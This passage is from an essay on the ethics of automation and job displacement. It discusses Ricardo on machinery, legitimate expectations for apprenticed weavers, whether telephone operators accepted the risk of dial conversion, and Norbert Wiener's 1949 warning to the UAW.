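David Ricardo, the most influential English economist of the time, had believed that machinery benefited every class once displaced workers found other jobs. He withdrew this opinion in 1821 in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

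Ricardo's example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays the year's wages. In a normal year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 profit. One year he sets half of them to build a machine, and ends the year with a machine and goods worth £7,500 each. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods and has £5,500 left for wages. He is as rich as before, but he can now pay fewer than half as many workers.

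Ricardo concluded that workers who thought machinery often hurt them were reasoning correctly, not merely prejudiced. He still thought it unwise for the state to discourage machines, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

The result depends on the capitalist paying for the machine out of the money for wages. Mill accepted the reasoning in 1848 but thought that employers usually paid out of new savings. He still wrote that "there cannot be a more legitimate object of the legislator's care" than the people sacrificed to progress. If machinery ever did shrink the funds for wages quickly, he thought lawmakers should slow its introduction. This duty does not depend on any earlier promise, so it would cover both an apprenticed weaver in Gloucestershire and a man who had bought a loom in Bolton the year before.

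### Legitimate expectations

The Gloucestershire weavers were claiming something more specific than relief. A legitimate expectation is one with good grounds, usually created by institutions, whose defeat calls for a response. The argument has five steps:

1. A worker expects to be able to follow a trade and has good reason to expect it.
2. Public institutions gave her that reason, through a law, an official assurance or a long-standing practice.
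3. She relied on it in a long-term plan, for example by giving up years of wages to train.
4. The institutions then changed course, and the plan failed.
5. They therefore owe her a response, such as notice, a gradual transition or compensation.

Most disagreement is about the last step. In *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, Brown points out that an expectation can be a prediction about what someone will do or a belief about what they should do, and that a legitimate expectation is both. Brown argues that the belief is justified when an agency with authority over the matter was responsible for the prediction. The worker can then say that the agency ought to do what it led her to expect. But Brown is writing about administrative agencies, and applying this to a parliament takes a further argument, because a parliament has to be free to change the law.

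The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who lived through the repeal of the woollen laws, thought that changes in the law should preserve people's existing entitlements. Brown objects that this does not explain why expectations based on law deserve more respect than those based on custom. In Yorkshire law and custom differed, since the statute required a seven-year apprenticeship and the cloth halls accepted five years.

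A well-known argument for taking expectations seriously began as a criticism of John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they are to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group. He also wrote that people who keep to the rules of a just society acquire legitimate expectations, which others must meet. In 1975 Allen Buchanan pointed out that these ideas conflict. New technology keeps changing which arrangement does most for the worst off, so a just society must keep revising its rules, and legitimate expectations can quickly stop being legitimate. Buchanan imagined a state programme that encourages people to train as medical technicians and is then scrapped while some are still preparing to enter it. These people lose time and money, but Buchanan thought their strongest grievance was that society had undermined their ability to make long-range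 plans and carry them out.

The obvious difficulty is that states encourage many plans. Quigley (2023), in *NIMBYism and Legitimate Expectations*, discusses the philosopher Melenovsky's objection that a student who took advanced classes to get into an elite university would have a claim to a place there. Quigley replies that the claim depends on how specific the encouraged plan is, since technician training leads to one occupation while a general degree leads to many. A statutory apprenticeship in weaving is about as specific as a state-encouraged plan can be.

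Another version of the argument does not depend on any particular law. States license professions, accredit courses and expect young people to choose a career, so people may reasonably expect enough stability to pursue one. The Finnish philosopher Juha Räikkä accepts that rules have to change and that nobody can expect a given rule to last for ever, but people can reasonably expect that rules will not change so often and so abruptly that planning becomes impossible. On this view, disrupting someone's plans once may be fair, because she can still make new ones, but constant disruption is unfair because it leaves her unable to plan at all.

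The scribblers' fear of a third apprenticeship was a fear of constant disruption. Spending seven years learning a trade is worthwhile if the trade lasts for the rest of a man's life. But if a machine takes over each new trade ten years after he starts to learn it, he spends seven years in every ten as an apprentice.

A critic may say that people who know how fast technology moves should expect instability. That doesn't seem to require giving up planning altogether, because farmers plan around harvests they can't predict. But farmers can do so only if bad years are fairly rare and they have something to live on when one comes. The expectation of stability may therefore be mostly a claim to such a reserve and to enough time between shocks. The case of American telephone operators raises the question of how far a worker's own knowledge of coming change weakens her claim.

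### The case against special protection

Persad (2017) argues in *Downward mobility and Rawlsian justice* that a just society would give people who lose from economic change nothing beyond what it gives everyone. One of his examples is automated trucking, where safer and more efficient vehicles displace most drivers. He argues that none of Rawls's principles entitles the drivers to special help. Losing a job does not take away anyone's vote, freedom of conscience or personal possessions. A hiring preference for former drivers would be unfair to immigrants, recent graduates and people in worse-paid jobs who are just as able and motivated. And a society that does as much as possible for the worst off has no money to spare for restoring the incomes of people who were doing better.

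Persad also does not think that legitimate expectations can fill the gap. He compares the state's promises to contracts, which a court will not enforce if performance turns out to be impossible or the terms unconscionable. If keeping a promise would leave the worst off with less than justice requires, the state should apologise and break it. Since citizens know that a just society will adjust its rules, they can make flexible plans. In a democracy, they also get warning from the debate before a law changes. They can count on a decent minimum income, equal liberties and a fair chance at other positions, which Persad thinks is enough to plan a life around.

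He is surely right that legal backing does not by itself make an expectation legitimate. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate British slave owners for emancipation and gave the enslaved people nothing. The owners had relied for decades on property that the law recognised, so they could have claimed to satisfy the first four steps of the argument above. A theory on which their claim is stronger than a Bolton weaver's is badly wrong, so the argument also needs a condition that the original rule was at least tolerably just.

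Persad is describing an ideal society, though, and he says that unjust ones raise harder questions. Woollen workers in 1809 did not have the guarantees that he would offer instead of special protection. Most of them could not vote, and the Combination Acts made their unions illegal. The minimum they could count on was parish relief, which the petitioners of 1786 plainly dreaded. They did not have a fair chance elsewhere, so it is hard to cite one as a reason they needed no compensation.

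### Apprentices and latecomers

A Gloucestershire boy who began a seven-year apprenticeship in 1790 would have finished in 1797, six years before the suspension. The law was old and often ignored, so he would have had some reason to doubt that it would protect him. But Parliament had left it in force, and juries and employers who disliked it could not repeal it. If Lees was right that a youth could learn weaving in a year, the boy in effect served the other six years for a legal privilege. If he could have earned five shillings a week more in those years, he gave up £78 for it. He would have a strong claim to some of this money, particularly if he kept quiet in 1803 because of the masters' pledge.

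His case for having the statute enforced is much weaker. Enforcement would have shut out the nine workers in ten who had not served an apprenticeship, along with women who had learned the work informally. Persad's point about unfairness to outsiders applies to them. The statute also protected him only from untrained competitors, and did not guarantee him a wage or forbid power looms. At most, Parliament owed him for what he lost by the repeal, which may have been a small part of what he eventually lost to machines. There is also some doubt about who should have paid, since his master had benefited from six years of cheap labour.

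Suppose a discharged soldier bought a cotton loom in Bolton in 1816. Parliament had repealed the apprenticeship rule two years earlier, and the rule may never have covered cotton, because it applied only to trades that existed in 1563. Nobody in authority had led him to expect a living from weaving. By the time his son took up the trade in 1828, a parliamentary committee had published its view that the power loom was displacing the handloom. Father and son have almost no claim under the argument from legitimate expectations, although they were probably poorer than the Gloucestershire man and had fewer ways out of the trade. The son may have started at eight, too young to weigh a committee's forecast.

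The argument from legal expectations mostly supports claims by workers who once held a privilege, so it cannot account for everything displaced workers are owed. Persad's guaranteed minimum and Mill's duty of relief suit the Bolton weavers much better, because neither depends on a promise. The man who had given up six years' wages because he trusted an assurance could then also receive compensation for the broken assurance.

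The clerk resembles the Bolton soldier more than the Gloucestershire apprentice, since no law reserved map checking for her. Quigley would add that market employers, unlike the state, have no general duty to preserve people's plans. But if her manager urged her to spend two years learning the company's own mapping system and said there would be work for her afterwards, the company created the expectation. It would be in much the same position as Parliament was towards the Gloucestershire weavers, except that it had only forty people to compensate.

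## American telephone operators, 1920 to 1940: knowing that change will come but not when

No law reserved switchboard work for American telephone operators, so they could not accuse the state of breaking an assurance, as the Gloucestershire weavers did. They also had good reason to expect machines. The first commercial automatic switchboard went into use in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) counted 5.4 million dial telephones at the end of 1930, nearly a third of the country's total. If workers' general knowledge about technology ever excuses the people who displace them, it should do so in this case.

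### One exchange at a time

At a manual exchange, a caller gave the number to an operator, who connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. On a dial telephone, turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange, so local calls no longer needed an operator. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies how this change affected one of the most common jobs for American women. By the early 1920s, AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operators were about half its workforce. Most were young, white and American-born. Up to 40% left each year, so roughly one in seven white American-born women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

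AT&T's Bell companies were slow to adopt mechanical switching. Almon Strowger, who invented the first system, offered to sell it to them, but according to the Richmond Fed they did not reply. Bell managers thought that human operators were more flexible and gave better service, and that dialling pushed work onto the customer. They changed their minds mostly because the network grew. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers has almost 50 million possible pairs of callers, and in a big city one call might pass through several operators. In 1917 AT&T's engineers began recommending mechanical switching for large cities. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, set out to explain why the change took nearly a century after the technology was invented. The last manual telephones in the Bell System, on Catalina Island in California, were converted to dial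 in 1978, according to AT&T's *100 years ago*.

The order in which cities converted to dial was hard to predict. Regional managers decided when to convert each exchange, and similar places sometimes converted years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not change until March 1939.

The company knew the date of each conversion, or "cutover", well in advance. Preparation took two to three years, because the local company had to get approval from regulators, install equipment, replace every telephone and print new directories. The switch took minutes. In April 1929 AT&T's house journal, Bell Telephone Quarterly, described a typical cutover, scheduled for midnight on a Saturday. Company representatives had visited many customers at home and watched them make practice calls, so that everyone knew the "day, hour, and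 minute" of the change. Some operators had trained for several weeks for the jobs that would remain, such as handling calls to nearby towns. The others had a goodbye party the evening before, and most of them cried. The article describes in detail how customers were instructed but does not mention when the company told the operators.

Staff numbers at one exchange, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics followed from 1925 to 1930, show how the change looked from inside:

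| Year | Telephones | Experienced operators | Operators in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | manual | 214 | 74 |
| 1926 | manual | 244 | 35 |
| 1927 | 98% dial | 186 | 1 |
| 1928 | 98% dial | 157 | 0 |
| 1929 | 98% dial | 123 | 6 |
| 1930 | 98% dial | 120 | 4 |

Experienced staff increased just before the cutover because the exchange had to maintain normal service while preparing for the change. An operator who judged her prospects by how busy the switchroom was would have felt safest in 1926. National figures would not have warned her either, because the census count of operators in the telephone industry rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, while AT&T was automating their work.

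The exchange may have dismissed few people. If 40% of its 279 operators and trainees had left in each of the next two years without being replaced, about 100 would have remained, fewer than it needed. Science News' *Dial Telephones Add Almost Seventy Thousand to Jobless* (March 1932) gave a different impression. The bureau had calculated that the Bell companies would have needed 69,421 more operators in 1930 if each had handled only as many calls as in 1921. These jobs were no longer needed, and many of the women who might have held them had never worked for the company.

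### What happened to the operators

To find out what happened to women already working as operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow individuals from one census to the next. Most women changed their surnames when they married, which made them hard to trace, so the researchers used family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch, where descendants had already attached the right census records to each woman. They traced about 27,500 operators from 1920 to 1930 or from 1930 to 1940, in cities of up to 100,000 people. They then compared operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, and checked whether the gap between the two groups differed in cities that had converted.

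Ten years later, operators in converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators than they would otherwise have been. The machine removed most of the work, but the drop was limited because most operators would have left within ten years anyway. It is a reduction of about a third in the number who stayed on because they had already been operators.

Women over 25 lost the most and were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any paid work ten years after the first census. Cutovers made operators of all ages who were still working about 10 percentage points more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Some older operators moved to other towns. Few women found other jobs with the telephone company or at the private switchboards of hotels and hospitals, the obvious places to look.

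A survey by the Women's Bureau, part of the US Department of Labor, records a little of what happened to operators between the ten-yearly censuses. The Bureau interviewed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after the cutover, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had jobs elsewhere, mostly in shops and offices or at private switchboards. Many had been out of work for a time and earned less than before. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them jobs.

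Young women who reached working age after a cutover did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% in converted cities, but the share of young women with jobs hardly changed. More of them became secretaries, typists and waitresses, and much of the growth in secretarial work came from industries that had not employed secretaries locally before. The employment estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error about as large as the number of operator jobs that disappeared. The occupations these women entered paid about 1% less on average, and employment did fall after cutovers in the cities the Depression had hit hardest.

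Knowledge was one of several advantages the younger women had. A sixteen-year-old in Lawrence in 1926 could see that the local exchange was hardly hiring, and she could take a typing course before she had put any years into the switchboard. A woman of thirty had already put in those years before anybody announced a date. Age, marriage and the hiring rules of the time also matter, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of information. But Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that the workers with the least time to adjust, and the most invested in the occupation, suffered most.

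### The argument that workers accepted the risk

Someone defending AT&T could argue as follows:

1. Operators knew that technology destroys jobs.
2. They were free to leave, and they stayed.
3. A person who knowingly and freely stays exposed to a risk accepts it.
4. A person who accepts a risk cannot complain when it comes about.
5. So operators who lost their jobs could not complain.

The argument has a legal precursor in assumption of risk, the idea that a person who knowingly and freely accepts a danger cannot complain when it comes about. Courts long used it to reject claims by injured workers, and Spengler and Connaughton trace how it shielded employers from liability for the harm industry did to people. It rested on the belief that anyone who faces a known danger has chosen to face it. The defence was still in use when dial telephones arrived. The issue of the government's *Monthly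 Labor Review* that carried the study of dial telephones also reported a court decision allowing the defence under the federal law on railway injuries. Congress abolished it for railway workers in 1939.

Courts have spent a long time working out when someone has really accepted a danger, in cases where employers had every incentive to claim that the worker had. Their rules are useful here even though losing a job is not a physical injury and no operator could have sued AT&T for installing a switch.

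The Arizona Court of Appeals (1979) set out the elements of the defence in the case of a nineteen-year-old who went deer hunting with a younger friend. The friend slipped, and his rifle went off, shooting the nineteen-year-old in both ankles. The defence applies only if the injured person actually knew about the particular risk, understood how large it was, and freely chose to face it. The court added that general knowledge of "a danger" is not enough. The nineteen-year-old had knowledge of a particular risk, because he knew that his friend was carrying a rifle with a bullet in the chamber and that it could go off if the friend fell. If he had known only that people sometimes get shot on hunting trips, he would have been in roughly the position of an operator in Lowell who had read in the newspaper that AT&T was installing dials.

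Step 3 of the argument therefore relies on an ambiguity. It is plausible for someone who knows about this particular risk, but step 1 is only the claim that operators knew about risks of this kind.

Operators did eventually learn more than that. Local newspapers nearly always reported cutovers, and Feigenbaum and Gross describe them as widely known. An operator in a small city could hardly miss a new exchange going up a few streets away, and by the last weeks she certainly knew. Her knowledge was general for years and then became specific, probably some months before the end. The defence gets stronger as the date approaches, provided she can still do something about it.

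Operators also found it hard to judge the size of the risk. A nineteen-year-old who planned to marry and leave within two years might lose a few weeks' pay in a cutover, while a senior operator of 35 could lose the last job she would ever have. Neither could have learned from a newspaper report that older operators would have such trouble finding other work.

Free choice is the hardest element to settle. The *Restatement Second of Torts 496A Assumption of Risk*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, gives the example of a contractor whose employer supplies a dangerous machine and, after a complaint, fails to repair or replace it. The contractor may be reasonable to keep working, because the danger is slight compared with the value of the work, but he has still accepted the risk. So a person can reasonably accept a risk, and some operators clearly did. A woman who took a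 temporary post in 1926 because the exchange needed extra staff until the cutover had no grounds for complaint when it ended.

But accepting a particular danger normally requires a safer alternative. The contractor can refuse that machine and take other work, but an operator could have avoided technological change altogether only by ceasing to work for a living, since shops, offices and factories were changing too. Pedestrians know that cars kill people, yet nobody thinks they consent to being run over when they cross the road.

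A good reply to the pedestrian example is that a careful driver who hits someone running out from behind a van has done nothing wrong, whether or not the pedestrian consented. AT&T might likewise say that it simply bought better equipment, but that argument is a justification that doesn't depend on what the operators knew. The Illinois Courts' jury instructions draw a related distinction by requiring an employer who says that a worker accepted the dangers of a job to prove first that its own negligence did not create the danger. A roofer who accepts the risk of working at a height has not also accepted the risk that the foreman will forget to fix the ladder. Similarly, even if an operator accepted that exchanges modernise, it does not follow that she accepted being the last to hear about it.

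### Two operators and two warnings

Ruth and Helen are hypothetical operators in the same city in 1924, both aged 30 and earning $20 a week. Ruth has heard that some exchanges in the state will convert within twenty years. Helen has learned that their own exchange will convert next June. Both face the same conversion, and neither wants to leave before she has to.

Helen can take an evening typing course that finishes in May. If Ruth takes it now and the exchange converts in 1938, she will have paid for a skill she has not used for fourteen years. She could repeat the course every few years to stay in practice, but she would be paying a good deal to prepare for something that may never happen.

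Saving is easier for Ruth than learning to type, because money keeps its value better than an unused skill. She might put aside a dollar a week, which would give her $260, or thirteen weeks' pay, after five years, but only about $40 if the cutover comes next June, forty weeks away. Helen can save $5 a week over those forty weeks because she knows that she will need the money soon and will not have to live so frugally for long. She starts her search for work with $200.

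Knowing when an exchange would convert mattered most to operators deciding whether to move. An operator in Lawrence who knew AT&T's plans in 1923 could have asked for a job in Lowell and worked another fifteen years at a manual switchboard. One who knew only that exchanges were converting had no reason to prefer Lowell. She could as easily have moved from Lowell to Lawrence, and would have paid to move without knowing whether it would help her keep her work.

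So Ruth's knowledge leaves her with few ways to protect herself. This suggests a test for when a worker's knowledge excuses the people who displaced her. It does so only if

- she knew that her own job was at risk, and roughly when
- she had a fair idea of what losing it would cost her
- she had an alternative that she could afford and could reach in the time left
- the company was not keeping back information that would have changed her decision.

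The excuse is stronger the more fully these conditions hold. Helen easily meets the first, but she meets the third only if someone in the city will hire a typist of 31. If nobody will, knowing the date gives her a year of worry, and AT&T cannot say that she chose to stay. The older operators in the census records suffered even though newspapers had reported the cutovers, which suggests that many of them were in this position.

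The last condition is the most contentious, because companies have honest reasons for keeping quiet. If half the operators quit on hearing the date, the exchange can't connect calls to the fire brigade. The company could prevent this by paying a bonus to everyone who stays until the last night. That costs money, but keeping the date secret harms the operators. Chinese courts have had to consider the separate question of whether an employer's advance knowledge should count against it in law.

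### Was the risk already in the wage?

Economists can also defend the company without relying on legal consent. Dangerous jobs often pay more than safe ones that need similar skills, because otherwise few people would take them. By this reasoning, if switchboard work carried a known risk of displacement, its pay should have included extra for that risk, and operators who lost their jobs had already been compensated through their wages.

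Suppose a job carries a 2% chance each year of a $40,000 loss. The average loss is 0.02 × $40,000, or $800 a year, so a fair premium is at least $800. Most people would want more, because losing $40,000 hurts more than fifty times as much as losing $800. A standard model assumes that each doubling of income is worth the same to a person. On that assumption, a worker who earns $60,000, and would be left with $20,000 in a bad year, needs about $1,280 extra a year to be as well off as in a safe job.

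A worker who receives $800 a year and loses her job at the end of the third year has collected $2,400 towards a loss of $40,000. That alone doesn't make the bargain unfair, since a fire insurer can also lose a lot on a house it has covered for three years. But the insurer can cover that loss with premiums from thousands of other houses, most of which don't burn down, while the worker has only the $2,400.

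The premium also depends on people knowing the risk. If an operator believes that her yearly chance of losing her job is 0.25% when it is 2%, she will ask for only $100 extra a year, which is $700 too little. Once the company has signed the contract for next June, the loss is certain, but if she has not heard, she will still ask for only $800. If she knew, she would want close to $40,000 to stay on and give up the chance to protect herself, or she would start looking for another job immediately.

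Defenders of the argument can answer that not every worker has to know about the risk. If enough careful workers learn of it and refuse the job at the old wage, the employer must raise pay for everyone, including those who don't know. In the same way, a hotel's prices can reflect its reputation even for guests who have not heard of it. This is a good answer in some markets.

The argument that wages compensate workers for the risk of automation fits telephone operators badly. With 40% of them leaving every year, AT&T was constantly hiring, and its wages had to attract eighteen-year-old girls who expected to stay only a few years. Suppose a cutover to dial service would cost such a girl $500 at today's prices, and the chance of one is 2% a year. An extra $10 a year would compensate her for the risk. A career operator with $40,000 at stake would need $800, but the company can staff its switchboards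 by paying $10. The wage could therefore be fair to most operators while providing almost no compensation to the women over 25 who, according to census evidence, lost most.

Operators also received no obvious pay premium for the risk of losing their jobs to machines. Feigenbaum and Gross report that they earned about as much as typists and stenographers, whose jobs were not being automated at the time. The jobs differed in other ways, so similar pay does not prove there was no premium. But operators were in a poor position to bargain for one, because AT&T was usually the only telephone company in a city and company unions had replaced the operators' independent unions in the early 1920s.

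### Whether workers should have known

A defender of AT&T could still argue that the operators should have found out, even if they did not know. The Supreme Court of California treated this as a different defence from the claim that someone knew of a danger and accepted it. A person who could have discovered the danger by taking ordinary care has been careless. Carelessness can be a reason for them to bear part of their own loss, but it isn't consent, because nobody agrees to what they have failed to notice.

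An operator who took ordinary care in 1930 could have known that about 32% of Bell telephones had dials. By 1940 the figure was 60%, so about four in ten of the telephones that were still manual in 1930 changed over within the decade, or roughly 5% a year. If each manual telephone was equally likely to be converted, an operator who foresaw the national trend perfectly would have known that she had about a one-in-twenty chance of a cutover in any given year.

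It is hard to blame an operator for failing to predict when her city would convert, since more research would not have helped her much. Feigenbaum and Gross, two economists with complete census records, later tried to explain the dates using each city's population, income, education, unionisation and history of strikes. Bigger cities usually converted earlier, but these factors and the city's state together explained only about a third of the variation in timing among the 332 cities that had converted by 1940.

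AT&T's forecast was much better. According to its records from the 1910s, the company projected that automatic equipment would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%. The number of young operators in smaller cities ultimately fell by 50% to 80%. The company's engineers understood the equipment, but their more important advantage was that their employer would decide when to install it.

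Outsiders making the same kind of forecast for the whole economy have done less well. The best-known attempt is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model on those judgements to score 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Telephone operators scored 0.97, meaning that automation was close to certain, more than ninety years after AT&T began replacing them. *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019) lists that score alongside 0.96 for switchboard operators and 0.99 for cargo and freight agents.

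Some of the occupations rated at high risk did shrink. Telemarketers scored 0.99, and their number in America fell by more than half within about ten years. But accountants and auditors scored 0.94, and official figures show their number growing from about 1.3 million in 2012 to 1.5 million in 2022. Heavy lorry drivers scored 0.79, and their number grew from about 1.7 million to 2.2 million. Application developers and writers each scored about 0.04, which put them among the safest occupations. Language models now write both code and prose, and Raymond and Dillon found that firms hired fewer technical staff after adopting GitHub Copilot.

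This does not quite refute Frey and Osborne. They estimated what computers would be able to do, and an employer may keep accountants for years after software can do their work. The second decade of their forecast also runs until 2033. But the ranking is a poor basis for blaming anyone, because even people who took more than ordinary care to follow it could have chosen badly. An accountant who took it seriously in 2013 and left the profession would have abandoned a growing one, while a student who chose programming because it looked safe could have graduated just as firms were cutting back on junior hires.

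The telephone case does not quite fit Arnet's view that such job losses are bad luck. Operators could not have predicted the date of the change, but a manager in the regional company had chosen it and could have told them.

### What general knowledge does justify

Knowing that change will come, even without knowing when, still gives a worker reason to take small precautions that would help with many kinds of trouble. Ruth's dollar a week would be useful if she fell ill or her husband lost his job, as well as if the exchange converted. Keeping up friendships outside the company would also help, as would learning long-distance work when a supervisor offers to teach it. If she could easily have saved thirteen weeks' pay and saved nothing, she is responsible for some of the hardship in those weeks.

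Knowing that change will come also limits what an operator can reasonably expect. One who had read about dials for ten years could not claim that she had counted on working a manual switchboard until she retired. Any legitimate expectation would have to be more modest, such as decent treatment when the change came. An employer also has no need to remind its staff that the technology exists.

But a duty to prepare is mostly a duty to oneself and one's family. Ruth does not owe it to AT&T, and failing in it does not release AT&T from what it owes her. If a man leaves his front door unlocked, his friends may call him careless, but the burglar has no standing to do so. AT&T may have been entirely right to install the dials. The comparison applies only if it trained women for a career at a switchboard it had already decided to remove, which would have needed an excuse.

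How much a worker can prepare also depends on her pay. A woman supporting a mother and two children on $20 a week may have nothing left to save, even if she knows that change will come eventually. The advice to save and retrain is therefore most useful to people with good salaries and transferable skills, who tend to need it least.

The map clerk's situation is closer to Ruth's than to Helen's. Ten years of news about warehouse robots and chatbots gave her a reason to keep some savings and perhaps to learn how mapping software worked, but not to leave in March rather than the following year. Her company must have known more by the time it tested the software on its own maps. If it had told her then, and she had ignored the warning and stayed, it could fairly have said that she accepted the risk.

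## Norbert Wiener in 1949: an engineer refuses a job and warns a union

The telephone operators depended on their employer for news of the machines that would replace them. In 1949 American car workers had a chance to hear such news from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who could have helped build the machines. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. On 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW), a union with about a million members. Wiener had just turned down a company that wanted his advice on automation, and he offered to help the union instead.

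### The letter

Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, explained that a leading industrial corporation, which he did not name, had asked him whether it should start making servo-mechanisms, devices that control a machine by measuring and correcting its movements. He told Reuther he would have advised the company to build a small, cheap, fast computer and feed it readings from photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments. The computer would turn shafts, and sensors would send the shafts' positions back to it. If an arm that should have moved forty centimetres had moved only thirty-eight, for example, the computer could move it the other two.

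The computer would take its instructions from a tape, so a factory could give it a new task without building a new machine. Wiener thought that such flexible, mass-produced equipment would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", and gave the car assembly line as an example. Under the existing industrial system, he wrote, the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous". He guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years, but that it might come within two if a war took workers into the armed forces and factories had to replace them quickly.

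Wiener did not want to be responsible for this, so he refused the company unconditionally. But he admitted that refusing was not enough, because the method was so obvious that other people would soon suggest it. He proposed that the union could either take part in producing the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that served workers, or suppress the ideas completely. He promised to support either policy without payment. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener expected to look for a company with an honest and liberal labour policy and give it his ideas, though he knew of none that was both trustworthy and strong enough to keep control of them. He objected to the likely owners of automatic factories rather than to the factories themselves.

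### What came of the warning

Reuther replied by telegram that he wanted to meet once his negotiations with Ford were over. The two men wrote to each other until 1952, according to the Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009), but they never produced a joint plan. Wiener also warned a leader of the typographers' union that machines would take over the trade within a generation. According to Adamson's *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, the union largely ignored him, and the machines arrived within that time. Wiener later complained that union officials came too directly from the workbench to think far ahead about their craft. In 1949 he wrote an article for the New York Times warning of an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty", but the newspaper did not print it, according to an account by the journalist John Markoff reposted by BeyondTHC. When Wiener gave the warning in public,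 people often dismissed him as an alarmist, according to Time's *Come the Revolution*.

The UAW already had a different policy. Its 1948 contract with General Motors gave workers a yearly rise based on growth in productivity from new technology, according to the union history on MotorCities. The union was taking a share of the gains without owning any machines, but only people who still work for the company receive such a rise. Parker (2022), in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*, found that large industrial unions knew automation displaced workers but cautiously embraced it, partly because it was expected to improve the jobs of those who remained. New York's newspaper typographers, by contrast, delayed the machines through a long and costly campaign.

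Wiener gave dates for his forecast, so it can easily be checked. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". At the worst point of that depression, about a quarter of American workers had no job. The Korean War began ten months after Wiener's letter, though it called up far fewer people than the world war he feared, and by 1953 American unemployment had fallen below 3%. It was 5.5% ten years after the letter and 3.5% after twenty. Bailey, in *Were the Luddites right?*, is correct that the mass unemployment never came.

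But the technical part of the forecast was good. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, twelve years after the letter. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* cites an estimate that more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 UAW members, lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, which began in the 1960s. So Wiener was wrong about technological unemployment and largely right about displacement. The essay calls his predictions naive because he ignored how an economy creates new work. The criticism is fair for his public claims about the whole country, but it matters less for his warning to Reuther, whose members were among those who lost their jobs.

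One reader of the essay objected that Wiener was writing about machines that replace human judgement, whereas machines until then had mostly replaced muscle. That objection is stronger now that AI does a good deal of office work. Even so, Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener*, finds that AI has affected the number of entry-level jobs but that unemployment has not risen dramatically.

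Wiener's conduct suggests three duties that an engineer who foresees displacement might have:

- to decline the work
- to warn the people at risk
- to change the design of the technology or who controls it.

### Declining the work

Wiener lost a consulting fee by refusing, but he kept his professorship. Most engineers would lose more. A junior engineer at the software firm that sells to the map company might lose her job for refusing to write a map-checking program, and the firm could give the task to a colleague the same afternoon.

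The benefit of refusing is mostly delay, which can still be worth something. Suppose that Wiener's refusal held up a machine by three months, and that the machine would replace 500 workers who earn $60 a week. The workers would earn another $390,000 in total (13 weeks × 500 × $60), and some would use the time to find other work. The company and its customers would lose savings in those months, so much of the workers' gain is a transfer from them. An engineer with rare knowledge can cause a longer delay than one who is easy to replace. The case of Mechanize raises the separate question of whether being replaceable removes responsibility.

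In 1947 Wiener had already announced that he would not share work that might help people to bomb or poison the defenceless. The reasons for refusing seem weaker for a car factory, because the machine that displaces workers also makes cheaper cars, and it might do little harm if there were better arrangements for the workers.

Matthew Marshall, a roboticist at Kennesaw State University in Georgia, takes a stricter view in *A Roboticist's Guide to the Engineering Ethics of Job Automation*. He uses three ethical theories to examine whether it is right to develop new technology that replaces jobs, and whether it is right to apply existing technology that does.

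Virtue ethics concerns a person's character. For Aristotle, a virtue lies between too much and too little of something, so courage lies between cowardice and foolhardiness. Marshall adds that a truthful roboticist doesn't ignore the harm automation does, and that a properly ambitious one doesn't want success however much it harms others. He concludes that a courageous and ambitious engineer will avoid job-replacing work unless extraordinary circumstances make avoiding it imprudent. She might also campaign for policies that protect workers.

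This conclusion is too quick, because a truthful engineer also has to notice the good that automation does. Welding can cause lung infections, heart disease and cancer, and according to *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Issues* (2018), a column for robotics engineers, robots have greatly reduced these illnesses in car factories. An engineer who refused to build welding robots would have protected jobs that were making people ill. It is also unclear how much courage a person should show, since resigning in protest may be brave for a professor with savings but foolhardy for someone whose visa depends on her job.

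Deontology judges an act by whether it follows a moral rule. In Immanuel Kant's version, a person should act only on a principle she could want everyone to follow. Marshall tries the principle "I will work to create technology that eliminates jobs." If everyone followed it, all jobs would eventually disappear, including the roboticist's, so the principle fails. But he admits the result depends on the wording. A roboticist could describe the same work as creating technology that makes its owners richer, and that principle would pass.

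Marshall therefore turns to another version of Kant's test, which asks whether the principle could be a law of nature. He argues that a species naturally acts to expand, and that impoverishing most of its members works against this. He concludes that, because automation increases inequality, a roboticist must not develop new job-replacing technology in a country without a basic income or something similar. Using existing technology may be permissible, because today's machines cannot eliminate every job.

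The test counts too many acts as wrong. If every medical researcher succeeded in wiping out a disease, doctors would have no work, but nobody thinks this makes medical research wrong. The distinction between new and existing technology also has odd results. The engineer who wrote the first map-checking program would have done wrong, while a contractor who installed it at a hundred companies could be blameless despite displacing far more people.

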